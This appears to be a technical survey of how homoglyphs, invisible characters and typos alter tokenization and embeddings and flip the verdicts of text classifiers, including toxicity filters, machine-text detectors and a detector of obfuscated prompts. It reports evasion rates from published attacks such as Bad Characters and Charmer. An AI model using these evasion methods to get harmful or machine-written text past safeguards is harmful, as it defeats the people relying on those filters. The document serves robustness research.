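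The rules give the following results for "invoice". "Restored" means that the tokenizer goes on to cut exactly the clean word.

| Change to "invoice" | Uncased BERT | Cased BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space or joiner | restored | restored |
| Soft hyphen | restored | restored |
| Tag character | restored | restored |
| Variation selector | restored | still altered |
| Added accent (invóice) | restored | still altered |
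| Full-width letter | still altered | still altered |
| Cyrillic "о" | still altered | still altered |
| Missing letter | still altered | still altered |

A variation selector inside "invoice" doesn't change the embedding from an uncased BERT model, because the tokens stay the same. In a cased model the selector stays in the word, and if the vocabulary has no entry for it, "invoice" becomes the unknown token. Test results for invisible characters are therefore of little use for predicting how other models behave unless the tokenizer and its settings are reported.

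Uncased BERT also removes an added accent, which none of the Unicode operations in the previous section did. The drawback is that "résumé" and "resume" become the same word.

The same model can receive different input from different software. TensorFlow's *text.FastBertNormalizer* replaces control characters with spaces instead of deleting them. If it counts a zero-width space as a control character, as Hugging Face's code does, "invoice" with that character after the "o" becomes two words, "invo" and "ice". By default, it also keeps accents and capitals. Apache OpenNLP's *Class WordpieceTokenizer* does no cleaning, so a developer who picks it by mistake loses that protection without changing the model. Its documentation directs developers who want the full BERT procedure to a different class.

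Deletion is less common outside the BERT family. Of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, only mBERT and XGLM remove zero-width characters or convert them to standard ones. Eleven keep them as tokens, and ByT5 keeps each one as three bytes. XGLM also applies NFKC, which converts full-width letters to ordinary ones. When the researchers wrote English questions in full-width letters, the model with XGLM's tokenizer lost 7% of its accuracy, and the other thirteen lost between 51% and 73%.

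### How the change spreads through the model

The model looks up a vector in its table for each token that remains after cleaning and cutting. The table has no information about spelling. The vectors for "doctor" and "doct" are separate lists of numbers, and training adjusted each based on the texts where that token appeared. The same applies to whole words that differ by one letter. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Six of their fourteen models then chose a wrong answer, although both words have their own entries.

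Next, attention carries the difference to the other words. Attention is the part of a transformer layer that combines information from different tokens. For token i in a text of n tokens, one attention unit, or head, computes

zᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ.

Here vⱼ comes from the current vector of token j, and the weight aᵢⱼ controls how much token j contributes to token i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If "invoice" breaks into three pieces, three new terms replace one in this sum for every word in the message, and the weights of the other words change to keep the total at 1. "Pay" therefore leaves the layer with a different vector even though nobody edited it, and the next layer starts from these changed vectors. The two extra pieces also move "by" and "Friday" two positions later, which matters in models that use word order.

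Attention can also repair some of the damage, since "Please pay the attached" strongly hints at what follows. Tsuji and colleagues looked for such repair in language models that generate text. They gave each model short definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, here "cygnet". They used only definitions that the model had answered correctly without typos. Then they estimated which word in each definition mattered most to the answer and inserted a random letter or digit into it. With one such typo, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 still answered 86% correctly, and the 27-billion-parameter version answered 95% correctly.

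The researchers next identified the 0.5% of neurons, the model's small computing units, that responded most specifically to typos. Switching these off in the smallest model lowered its accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons also help the model process correctly spelt text. Embedding models use similar layers and may repair typos in a similar way, but Tsuji and colleagues didn't test any.

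The last step is pooling. Suppose that the clean message has n tokens with final vectors h₁ to hₙ and average h̄, and that the edit replaces token k with m pieces whose final vectors add up to G. If attention left all the other vectors unchanged, the average would move by

h̄′ − h̄ = (G − hₖ − (m − 1)h̄) / (n + m − 1).

The sentence "Please pay the attached invoice by Friday." has n = 8 if each word and the full stop take one token each. "Invoice" supplies one of the eight vectors. If it splits into three pieces, they supply three of ten, so the damaged word counts for more in the average than the intact word did. The same split in a 200-token message moves the average roughly a twentieth as much, because the denominator is 202 instead of 10. An edit has more effect in short texts, such as phone messages, because they have less clean text to offset it.

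In real models, changing a character in one word also changes the vectors of the other words through attention. Some models use only the first token's vector as the embedding, so an edit later in the text can affect the embedding only through attention.

### What random noise does to nine embedding models

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured the combined effect of these steps in nine embedding models with 23 million to 335 million parameters. All nine had gone through contrastive training on pairs of related and unrelated texts.

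The main test used pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity. For each model, the researchers ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and compared that ranking with the human one. On clean text, the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then repeated the test at increasing noise rates ε, up to 0.5. Character noise replaced each character with a random one with probability ε, and word noise deleted each word with the same probability. Other runs used neighbouring-key typos, swaps of adjacent letters and typical text-scanning errors.

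Character noise did far more damage than word noise at the same rate. The models kept 87% to 89% of their score on clean text when 10% of words were deleted, but 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were replaced. In a second test, the models had to find relevant scientific documents for a noisy query. They kept 92% to 97% of their search quality under word noise and 56% to 77% under character noise.

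To compare whole curves, Tao and colleagues fitted the formula

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A),

where ρ(ε) is the score at noise rate ε. The constant k, the decay rate, describes how fast the score falls, and 1 − A is the share that noise never removes. For all nine models A came out at about 1, which leaves e^(−kε). Under word noise, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for every model. Under character noise it was several times higher and varied much more.

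| Model | Parameters (millions) | Pooling | k under character noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| gtr-t5-base | 110 | average | 5.68 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 110 | average | 6.54 |
| e5-large-v2 | 335 | average | 7.21 |
| e5-base-v2 | 110 | average | 7.41 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 335 | first token | 7.97 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 137 | average | 8.28 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 33 | average | 8.34 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 23 | average | 8.38 |
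| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 110 | first token | 8.70 |

Model size helps only a little. The large E5 and BGE models have three times as many parameters as their base versions, but their decay rates are just 3% and 8% lower. Contrastive training appears to matter more. The original BERT and RoBERTa models, which were trained without it, decayed at rates of 12.9 to 28.8, so embeddings taken directly from them are likely to degrade faster. Further training on deliberately noisy text can also slow the decay.

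The formula is less accurate at low noise. For decay rates of 5.68 to 8.70, it predicts that 42% to 57% of the score remains when 10% of characters are wrong, but the measured range is 51% to 63%. The decay rates are useful for comparing models, but the measurements are more reliable for estimating the loss at a particular noise level.

Character errors also damage more words than word deletion does at the same rate, and this alone explains much of the difference between the two kinds of noise. At a 10% character error rate, the seven-letter word "invoice" has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of having no errors. In the full billing message, an average of 2.8 of the seven words would contain at least one wrong letter, while deleting 10% of the words would remove an average of only 0.7 words.

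Tao and colleagues also measured how much noise changed the token sequence. They divided the Levenshtein distance between the clean and noisy token sequences by the length of the clean one. At a noise rate of 10%, this value for WordPiece tokenizers was 0.72 under character noise and 0.09 under word noise, a ratio of nearly 8. Across five tokenizer families and all noise rates, the ratio ranged from about 4 to 10. These ratios compare character and word noise at equal rates, although the paper sometimes presents them as the effect of a single character edit. A single changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and a single deleted word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

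Token disturbance only partly explains how far an embedding moves. Among edits that changed the token sequence by the same amount, word edits moved the embedding about three times as far as character edits. Unlike a deleted word, a misspelt word leaves some trace of itself in its tokens, and the context can help the model recover it. Token disturbance also doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Under character noise, gtr-t5-base had the largest token disturbance, at 0.86, but the lowest decay rate of the nine models.

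All of this noise was random, so the figures are a limited guide to evasion. Random replacement often changes words like "the" or "by", and the results are averages over more than a thousand inputs. Someone trying to mislead a filter can edit only the words that matter most, which made edits far more damaging in the phishing study by Chiuseni and colleagues. But replacing a tenth of all characters changes much more of the text than a typical typo does, and nobody checked whether people could still read the sentences easily. The experiments also left out invisible characters and did not test look-alike letters from other alphabets separately.

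The scores also measure how well embeddings rank sentence pairs, not how often a classifier makes mistakes. A model that keeps 55% of its similarity score doesn't necessarily misclassify 45% of messages, because an embedding can move far without crossing the boundary between two classes.

### How much depends on the tokenizer

If broken tokens cause much of the damage, a model that reads single characters should be less affected. Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a transformer that takes characters as input. A wrong letter changes one unit of that input and leaves the boundaries of the others unchanged. The researchers gave CANINE and three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) the same contrastive training and compared them at a noise rate of 10%.

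| Model | Score kept, 10% of characters replaced | Score kept, 10% of words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| CANINE | 70% | 85–90% |
| Three subword models | 49–55% | 85–90% |

The four models had similar results when words were deleted, so CANINE is unlikely to be more robust in general. Character noise still lowered its score by 30% without breaking any tokens, so wrong letters do some harm on their own. CANINE also differs from the other three in its architecture and earlier training, and the experiment can't separate those differences from the effect of the tokenizer.

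Another result from the same paper supports the role of tokens. Under character noise, the spread among the nine models' curves (their standard deviation divided by the mean) was 14.2%. Within groups that shared a tokenizer, it fell to 5.6% and 8.6%. Models in these groups often share an architecture too, which weakens this evidence.

For the second result, the researchers kept the number of wrong characters fixed but grouped them into increasingly long runs. Twelve wrong characters in a row affect fewer words than twelve scattered ones. As the runs grew, the token distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between the models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. Because only the placement of the errors changed, the link between token disturbance and the models' disagreement is more convincing.

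Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect more strictly. They trained fourteen language models with the same architecture, starting values and collection of training text, varying only the tokenizer. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions that native speakers of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish had altered in realistic ways, and measured the relative loss of accuracy. These models predict text and don't produce embeddings for a classifier, so the results show how much tokenizers can matter but not how much accuracy a filter would lose.

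The models clearly differed in how much accuracy they lost, but the losses didn't follow vocabulary size. Across all categories of change, the model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost the least, an average of 17% against 22% to 27% for the others. TokenMonster has only 32,000 entries and was built from English text alone. The researchers suspect that it does well because its design limits the number of ways it can split the same word. Its model also had less accuracy to lose, since it scored lowest on the clean questions, at 76% compared with an average of 84%.

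The byte-based ByT5 gives a useful comparison with CANINE, because here the rest of the model was the same.

| Change to the text | Loss with ByT5 | Average loss, 14 tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| English typos | 17% | 15% |
| English neighbouring-key errors | 19% | 18% |
| English deleted characters | 9% | 13% |
| Turkish typos | 11% | 17% |
| Turkish neighbouring-key errors | 13% | 24% |

ByT5 had a clear advantage in Turkish, where words carry many endings and subword tokenizers cut them into more pieces, but it was about average in English. CANINE's lead over subword models in the noise experiment therefore may not extend to a few ordinary typos in English. One possible reason is that the questions contained fewer errors than text with every tenth character replaced. Another is that ByT5 uses more tokens for the same text. Because the number of training tokens was fixed, its model was trained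 on 100 gigabytes of text, while most of the others were trained on more than 400.

Homoglyphs in the English questions lowered the fourteen models' accuracy by 11% on average. The drop ranged from 3% with the Phi-3 and XGLM tokenizers to 28% with Aya's. Small differences between models mean little, because the English part of the benchmark has an average of only 28 questions for each type of change, so one more wrong answer adds three or four points to the drop.

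The researchers tested zero-width characters only in Farsi and Chinese. In Chinese, the characters made almost no difference on average. In Farsi, the average loss was 24%. mBERT, whose tokenizer deletes the characters, had the smallest loss, at 9%, but XGLM lost 19% even though its tokenizer also removes or converts them. Correct Farsi spelling sometimes needs a zero-width non-joiner, so a tokenizer that deletes every zero-width character may also damage words that nobody altered.

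Larger models did only slightly better. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. Most of the improvement was in the category that includes typos and scanning errors, which agrees with Tsuji and colleagues' finding that larger models recover misspelt words better.

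## When does a moved embedding change the verdict?

A perturbed text gets a different verdict only if its embedding crosses the decision boundary, the set of points where the classifier's score equals its threshold. For a linear classifier, the distance an embedding moves is a poor predictor of whether it crosses, because only movement perpendicular to the boundary changes the score.

### The flip condition

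The score of a text x in a linear classifier is s = w·φ(x) + b. To keep the formulas short, let b include the threshold, so that the filter flags a text when s is 0 or more. If an edit moves the embedding from φ(x) to φ(x) + Δ, the new score is

s′ = w·(φ(x) + Δ) + b = s + w·Δ.

A flagged text escapes only if s′ is negative, which means that

w·Δ < −s.

Here s is the text's margin, the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. A borderline text has a small margin, so a small drop in score can get it past the filter. The shift changes the score by w·Δ, which equals ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the shift and the weight vector. A shift at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, however long it is, and a shift in the direction of w raises the score.

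Suppose that the billing filter uses embeddings of 768 numbers and length 1, and that w also has length 1. For the clean invoice message, let w·φ(x) be 0.30 and b be −0.20, so the margin is 0.10. An edit then produces an embedding whose cosine similarity to the clean one is 0.8. For vectors of length 1, the length of the shift is

‖Δ‖ = √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

The shift has length 0.63, six times the margin, but a random shift of that length typically moves the text only about 0.02 along w, up or down. This is because almost every direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to w, so a random vector of length 1 typically extends only about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 along it.

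Part of the shift is the same in every case because both embeddings have length 1. The new embedding is 0.8 times the old one plus a perpendicular step of length 0.6. The factor of 0.8 lowers w·φ(x) from 0.30 to 0.24, while the effect of the perpendicular step depends on its direction.

| Direction of the sideways step | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04, give or take 0.02 | flagged, in about 97% of cases |
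| As far against w as possible | −0.53 | missed |
| As far along w as possible | 0.61 | flagged |

All three perturbed texts have the same cosine similarity to the original. A shift of just 0.10 in the worst direction would move the message's embedding to the decision boundary while leaving the cosine similarity at 0.995. Cosine similarity to the clean text is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter will still catch the perturbed one.

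*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers in d dimensions, random noise has to be longer than the shortest shift that changes the verdict. The ratio of the two lengths grows in proportion to √d, which is about 28 for d = 768. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers intermediate cases, where someone can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. The factor is then √(d/m), or 10 when m is 1% of d.

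Someone who edits a text can partly control how its embedding moves, because a message allows thousands of different edits and each moves the embedding differently. This matches the theorem only loosely, since edits are discrete and can't reach every point in a set of dimensions.

The flip condition also applies to a fine-tuned transformer if φ(x) is the vector that enters its last linear layer. Nonlinear classifiers such as random forests have no single w, so the direction that matters varies from text to text.

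### Why perturbed texts may move the same way

If each perturbed text moved in its own random direction, random edits would get few texts past the filter except borderline ones. A large loss of recall therefore suggests that the shifts share a common component. Let μ be the average shift over many perturbed texts. Each text's score then changes by w·μ plus an individual amount that averages to zero. If w·μ is −0.12, a flagged text with a margin below 0.12 will typically no longer be flagged, even though its edits were random.

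One likely cause of a changed verdict is that the edit removes information the classifier relies on. For example, a billing filter learns to give high scores to embeddings that reflect words such as "invoice". An edit that makes the word unrecognisable removes part of what raised the score, so it would tend to push billing messages towards the harmless side.

The replacement tokens may add a second common shift. An altered word often breaks into rare tokens, whose vectors tend to point in similar directions. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how evenly token vectors spread over all directions, from 0 to 1. In RoBERTa, a widely used successor to BERT, the most frequent 30% of tokens scored 0.694 and the rarest 20% scored 0.315. In BART, another transformer, they scored 0.851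 and 0.515. Adding several rare tokens to different messages could therefore move them all in a similar way. These measurements cover only the input vectors, and later layers may strengthen or weaken the pattern.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested four language models on exam questions with Korean typos. Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, so a wrong keystroke can change a block or leave loose letters beside it. These typos moved the models' internal vectors at the last token in a common direction, whether or not the model still answered correctly. This shift was distinct from the difference between the vectors for clean questions that the model got right and those for clean questions that it got wrong.

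They then trained a linear classifier to recognise questions with typos from these vectors. Each test used only one type of error, which they had left out of the training data, and took its questions from a different collection. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random question with typos scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The four models averaged between 0.905 and 0.943. Swapped letters, which break up the syllable block, were easiest to recognise, at 0.971 to 0.990. The range was 0.843 to 0.922 when the typo dropped a block's final consonant, which leaves another valid block.

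Different kinds of typo therefore share a direction in these models, though the models generate text and don't produce embeddings for a filter. That direction needn't affect a verdict, because it could be at right angles to w. A program could then reliably detect typos in a message while the billing filter gave the message the same score as before.

The common shift can also point along w, which raises false positives. If a harmless message scores −0.05 and ordinary typos typically add 0.08, the filter will flag the misspelt version. Training on clean text does little to determine how a classifier treats unusual tokens, so the sign of w·μ may differ between classifiers that perform equally well on clean text. A test that perturbs only the target class can't reveal this problem because it includes no perturbed harmless texts.

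### Homoglyphs and detectors of machine-written text

Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, replaced random characters with homoglyphs in equal numbers of human-written and machine-written texts and ran seven detectors on them. One detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa called ArguGPT, classified 97% of clean academic abstracts correctly. With 5% of characters replaced, it classified every abstract as human-written, so its accuracy fell to 50%. The same happened on essays, news articles and stories.

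To see how homoglyphs affect ArguGPT's embeddings, Creo and Pudasaini removed its classification layer and averaged the vectors below it for abstracts with and without 10% homoglyphs. They then plotted the averages in two dimensions. Clean human texts and clean machine-written texts formed separate clusters, while human and machine-written texts with homoglyphs mixed in a third. They conclude that homoglyphs move texts into a region the classifier wasn't trained on, where embeddings no longer separate the classes well.

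The plotting method, UMAP, mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the gaps between clusters are not reliable distances. The verdicts are better evidence of a common shift. ArguGPT's recall and false-positive rate both fell to zero, which means it labelled no text machine-written. If each text had moved in a random direction, some would probably have stayed on the machine-written side.

Ghostbuster, another of the seven detectors, made the opposite mistake. It is also a linear classifier, but its features come from the probabilities that several language models assign to each token. The table gives its results on essays, with machine-written text as the target class. Creo and Pudasaini's tables swap the precision and recall headings, and the rates below correct for that.

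| Characters replaced | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 4% |
| 5% | 76% | 4% |
| 10% | 99% | 57% |
| 15% | 100% | 96% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

A few homoglyphs helped machine-written essays evade detection, but at a 10% replacement rate the detector wrongly flagged more than half of the human authors. These results don't come from embeddings, so they only illustrate how the same linear formula can behave when unusual characters change its inputs. They also show that adding more perturbation doesn't always increase evasion.

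*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports an October 2026 test in which random homoglyphs had a more gradual effect on another RoBERTa-based detector. The detector had always caught the machine-written texts used in the test when they were clean.

| Characters replaced | Average number replaced | Texts still caught | Mean probability assigned to "machine-written" |
|---|---|---|---|
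| 5% | 14.6 | 87% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 68% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 60% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 59% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 59% | 0.584 |

Evasion was 13% at the lowest rate and 41% at 20%, and it didn't rise at higher rates. The last two columns are almost identical, which would happen if nearly every text had a probability close to either 0 or 1. Homoglyphs therefore seem to have moved some texts far across the boundary and left others well inside it. The detector was probably confident about most texts, even though the mean probability was 0.59.

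The effect may level off because, as the rate rises, more of the replacements fall in words that already contain a homoglyph, where a second foreign letter does less damage than the first. That doesn't explain why 59% of the texts remained on the flagged side. Those texts may have started farther from the decision boundary, or their embeddings may have shifted in other directions, but the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

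ArguGPT and this detector both build on RoBERTa, but with 5% homoglyphs, every text escaped ArguGPT and only 13% escaped this detector. The architecture alone evidently doesn't determine the outcome. This detector was also strongly inclined to flag text. At its default probability threshold of 0.5, it classed 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-written, so many machine-written texts may have scored well above the threshold.

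The same work tested a threshold of 0.9999, which subtracts ln(0.9999/0.0001) ≈ 9.2 from every margin in the flip condition. False positives on the abstracts disappeared, but recall on clean machine-written text fell from 98.5% to 1.2%. The detector missed nearly all of the texts before anyone edited them, so the 97% homoglyph success rate at this threshold is almost no evidence of what homoglyphs do. In the same comparison, evasion at the default threshold was 30%, compared with 41% in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

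Changing the wording had much less effect than changing the letters. A language model rewrote machine-written texts three times to make them sound more human, and the detector still caught 95% of them. In another test, a program searched 50 texts for word substitutions that would lower the score and found none worth making in 49 of them. A paraphrase changes far more of what a person reads than 30 homoglyphs do, but it uses ordinary words, which the detector's training had prepared it for.

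### Errors by type of obfuscation

Homoglyphs are one way to disguise a text, but there are others. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents KOTOX, a collection of neutral and toxic Korean sentences with disguised versions of both. Three native speakers restored 500 of the disguised sentences, and their versions closely matched the originals, so readers could usually recover the meaning.

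Three classifiers trained only on undisguised sentences had their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, fall by very different amounts.

| Classifier | Undisguised sentences | Disguised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 | 65.9 |
| A RoBERTa model | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| A multilingual XLM-R model | 95.1 | 53.7 |

The classifier that did best on undisguised text did worst on disguised text. Training it on disguised sentences instead raised its F1 on such sentences to 89.6. The disguises were the same, but training had changed both the embeddings and the decision boundary.

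Lee and colleagues also broke down the errors of HateBERT by type of disguise, after training it on the disguised sentences.

| Type of disguise | What changes | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Phonological | Letters, with a similar pronunciation | 27% |
| Iconological | Characters, with a similar appearance | 29% |
| Transliteration | The script or language of a word | 29% |
| Syntactic | Order of syllables and spacing | 35% |
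| Pragmatic | Added symbols and emoji | 36% |

Added symbols caused the most errors, although they leave every word in place. Readers skip the symbols, but the model includes them in the sentence's vector. Changes to spacing and syllable order also had a high error rate, which may be because they alter token boundaries in many places at once.

The differences are hard to attribute to one type of disguise, because each sentence combines two to four types. A sentence with both emoji and look-alike letters counts in two rows, whichever of them caused the error. This overlap makes the rows' percentages more similar, so the true differences between types may be larger. The percentages also combine toxic sentences that the classifier missed with neutral ones that it flagged, so they don't measure evasion alone. HateBERT had already seen such disguises in training, and the types might rank differently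 for a classifier that hadn't.

### Does a small distance reveal a hidden weakness?

In the cases so far, the concern was that embeddings move too far. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, argue that disguised prompts can also be a problem when their embeddings come too close to those of harmless ones, leaving a detector fragile even when almost all its verdicts are correct. They call this latent embedding collapse.

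The dataset contained 10,000 generated examples in each of four classes. Clean prompts were harmless sentences built from templates. Prefix prompts had complete or partial instructions added before such a sentence, and suffix prompts had them added after it. Obfuscated prompts received a random mix of homoglyphs, zero-width characters, emoji, punctuation and fragments of instructions. Three BERT-family models trained to distinguish the four classes reached accuracies of 99.3% to 99.4%.

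The paper gives the distances between final embeddings for one of them, DistilBERT. These embeddings don't have length 1, so the distances can be much larger than in the billing example.

| Pairs of prompts | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and clean | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Clean and prefix | 25.79 | 0.17 |
| Clean and suffix | 25.65 | 0.23 |
| Clean and obfuscated | 24.34 | 4.51 |
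| Obfuscated and obfuscated | 3.33 | 6.23 |

The smallest distance between any clean prompt and any obfuscated one was 1.02. Mashaido and Das take this value and the large standard deviations in the last two rows as proof of collapse and severe instability.

At least one obfuscated prompt lay inside the clean cluster, since the minimum distance between an obfuscated and a clean prompt, 1.02, is less than the average distance between two clean prompts. But with 1,000 prompts of each kind, that minimum is the smallest of a million distances. It can only fall as the sample grows, and a single unusual prompt is enough to produce it.

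We can estimate how many prompts were unusual from the means and standard deviations. If 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay in the clean cluster, at the usual distance of 1.7, and the other 96% lay about 25.2 away, the mean distance between clean and obfuscated prompts would be 24.3 and the standard deviation 4.6, very close to the published values. The same 4% reproduces the last row if the rest of the obfuscated prompts form a cluster as tight as the others. The figures therefore fit a compact, well-separated class with a few stray members at least as well as they fit a class that is unstable throughout.

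Some of the strays may barely differ from clean prompts. The procedure applied each change with a certain probability, so a few prompts may have received almost none. Standard BERT tokenizers also delete zero-width characters, so a prompt with no other change would produce the same tokens as a clean sentence. A classifier couldn't tell such a prompt from a clean one, and a filter for harmful content wouldn't need to.

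The strays may be the prompts that the model misclassifies. Since the four classes are equal in size, 4% of one class is 1% of all prompts, close to the 0.7% that DistilBERT misclassified. The paper states that prompts stray even when predictions are correct, but it doesn't give the predictions for the closest pairs. If most of the strays are errors, the accuracy figure already includes them, and the gap between performance and robustness largely disappears.

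Distance alone doesn't cause a misclassification either. Two embeddings 1.02 apart get different verdicts only if the boundary passes between them, and the flip condition makes that less likely the closer they are. A small distance can even help a content filter, which will usually still catch the perturbed invoice message if the message stays close to its clean version. Closeness is harmful only when a text of the target class comes near harmless texts.

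Mashaido and Das add that larger models don't solve the problem, but they support this with two-dimensional plots and report distances only for DistilBERT. The share of obfuscated prompts near the clean cluster, along with their margins, would be much stronger evidence than the smallest distance.

### Random and chosen edits

Tests with random edits measure how far the common shift and chance move a text's embedding. Someone who can observe the classifier's response can keep only the edits that lower the score. Editing a few characters is then far more effective than editing at random, as in the phishing study by Chiuseni and colleagues.

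In the main tests of *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) allowed at most five chosen edits per text, all invisible or nearly so. The edits used homoglyphs, zero-width characters, control characters that change the order in which letters are displayed, and letters followed by a backspace that erases them on screen. On 250 toxic comments, homoglyphs, reordering and deletions each reduced the performance of a classifier published by IBM by up to 75%. In one example, the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

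Zero-width characters had no effect on this classifier, or on two others that label names and emotions. The researchers suspect that the tokenizers ignore these characters or that the models were trained on text containing them. If a tokenizer deletes the character, Δ is exactly zero wherever the character is inserted. The result doesn't extend to variation selectors, which the researchers don't list among their invisible characters and which some BERT tokenizers keep.

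In a harder task, the edits had to produce a specific answer. A RoBERTa model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the researchers targeted each of the three answers in turn. They succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts, though about a third would succeed without any edit because one of the three targets is the correct answer. The success rate was 79.6% when they could see only the model's answer and not its probabilities, so hiding the probabilities gave this model little protection against someone who could keep submitting texts.

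*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Charmer, an attack that uses visible edits. It inserts, deletes or replaces single characters, using only characters that already occur in the dataset. Charmer could make up to 10 edits per text, or 20 in the longer news articles. The models in the table had no defence against typos.

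| Task | BERT: verdicts changed | BERT: average edits | RoBERTa: verdicts changed | RoBERTa: average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 98.5% | 3.7 | 96.9% | 3.7 |
| Positive or negative film review | 100% | 1.5 | 99.5% | 1.8 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 97.7% | 1.9 | 97.9% | 2.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 100% | 1.1 | 100% | 1.2 |
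| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 97.0% | 1.6 | 97.2% | 1.6 |

A single edit changed about 64% of BERT's verdicts on film reviews. The much larger Llama 2-Chat, with 7 billion parameters, was hardly more robust. On three of the tasks, a faster version of the attack changed 93.5% to 97.1% of Llama 2-Chat's verdicts, using 1.7 to 2.6 edits on average.

For comparison, about 15 random homoglyphs released 13% of texts in the October 2026 test. The models, tasks and text lengths differ, so these numbers can't be compared exactly, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. A few well-chosen edits can still change most of the verdicts that random edits leave unchanged.

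Some of Charmer's successes may be invalid, though, because an edit that produces a different real word can change the correct answer in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers checked similarity with a separate sentence encoder and didn't ask readers. The average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed texts was 0.84 to 0.95, but two texts can have a high similarity and still differ in meaning or receive different verdicts.

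The results also come from attacks in which the attacker can submit many versions of a text and see the model's scores. A sender who gets one attempt and no response from the filter is closer to the random case, so the figures for undefended models are best read as a worst case. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that spelling defences could lower the success rate sharply, but only under strict limits on which characters the attacker could change.

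## Why do character n-grams change less, and when do they fail?

An edit to one character changes only the character n-grams that contain it. A few edits therefore leave most of the input unchanged for a classifier that counts these n-grams, which limits how far its score can move. Each further edit raises that limit, until the score can move far enough to change the classification.

### How many n-grams one edit can change

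A text of L characters contains L − n + 1 n-grams, one starting at every position except the last n − 1. A character in the middle of the text belongs to n of them. Jokinen and Ukkonen use this fact to search for approximate matches in *Two algorithms for approximate string matching in static texts*, and show that replacing or deleting a character destroys at most n n-grams. Inserting a character destroys at most n − 1, those that span the insertion point. A substitution or insertion also creates at most n new n-grams, and a deletion creates at most n − 1.

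The next table applies this to "invoice" with n = 3. The sign □ stands for the variation selector and _ for a space.

| Form | Trigrams | Original trigrams left, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | inv, nvo, voi, oic, ice | 5 |
| Cyrillic "о" | inv, nvо, vоi, оic, ice | 2 |
| Variation selector after "o" | inv, nvo, vo□, o□i, □ic, ice | 3 |
| Typo (invoce) | inv, nvo, voc, oce | 2 |
| Split word (in voice) | in_, n_v, _vo, voi, oic, ice | 3 |

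A classifier that counts whole words loses "invoice" completely in all four cases.

The position of the edit also matters, since changing the first or last letter of "invoice" affects only one of its five trigrams. Many programs also count n-grams that include the edge of a word, which gives the outer letters more weight. *Feature extraction*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, compares "words" with the typo "wprds". With a space added at each end, each has six 2-grams, and they share four.

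Edits that are close together do less damage than the same number spread out, because they change some of the same n-grams. Augsten (2023), in *Similarity Search*, compares "peter" with "petal", which differs only in the last two letters. With two padding characters at each end, "peter" has seven trigrams. Three of them also appear in "petal", so the edits changed four, whereas two substitutions farther apart could have changed six.

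### What a single edit does to the score

If a text of 100 characters has 98 different trigrams, one substitution in the middle replaces three of them. The old and new count vectors then share 95 entries, and their cosine similarity is 95/98, or about 0.97. Word counts are just as stable by this measure. If the same text has 17 different words and the misspelt one has no position in the vector, the cosine similarity is √(16/17), also about 0.97. Character n-grams are more useful because they can preserve part of the edited word.

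Suppose a word classifier gives "invoice" a weight of 2.0, and a trigram classifier gives each of its five trigrams 0.4. Any of the edits in the table removes the full 2.0 from the word classifier's score. The Cyrillic letter removes 1.2 from the trigram classifier's score, and the variation selector removes 0.8.

Real weights are less even. The trigram "ice" also occurs in "price" and "office", and "inv" in "invite", so both are probably weaker evidence of billing mail than "nvo" or "voi". Only "inv" and "ice" remain when the "o" changes, so the classifier may keep less than two fifths of the word's weight.

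For any linear classifier that adds up weighted counts, the change in score is exactly

s′ − s = (weights of the new n-grams) − (weights of the lost n-grams).

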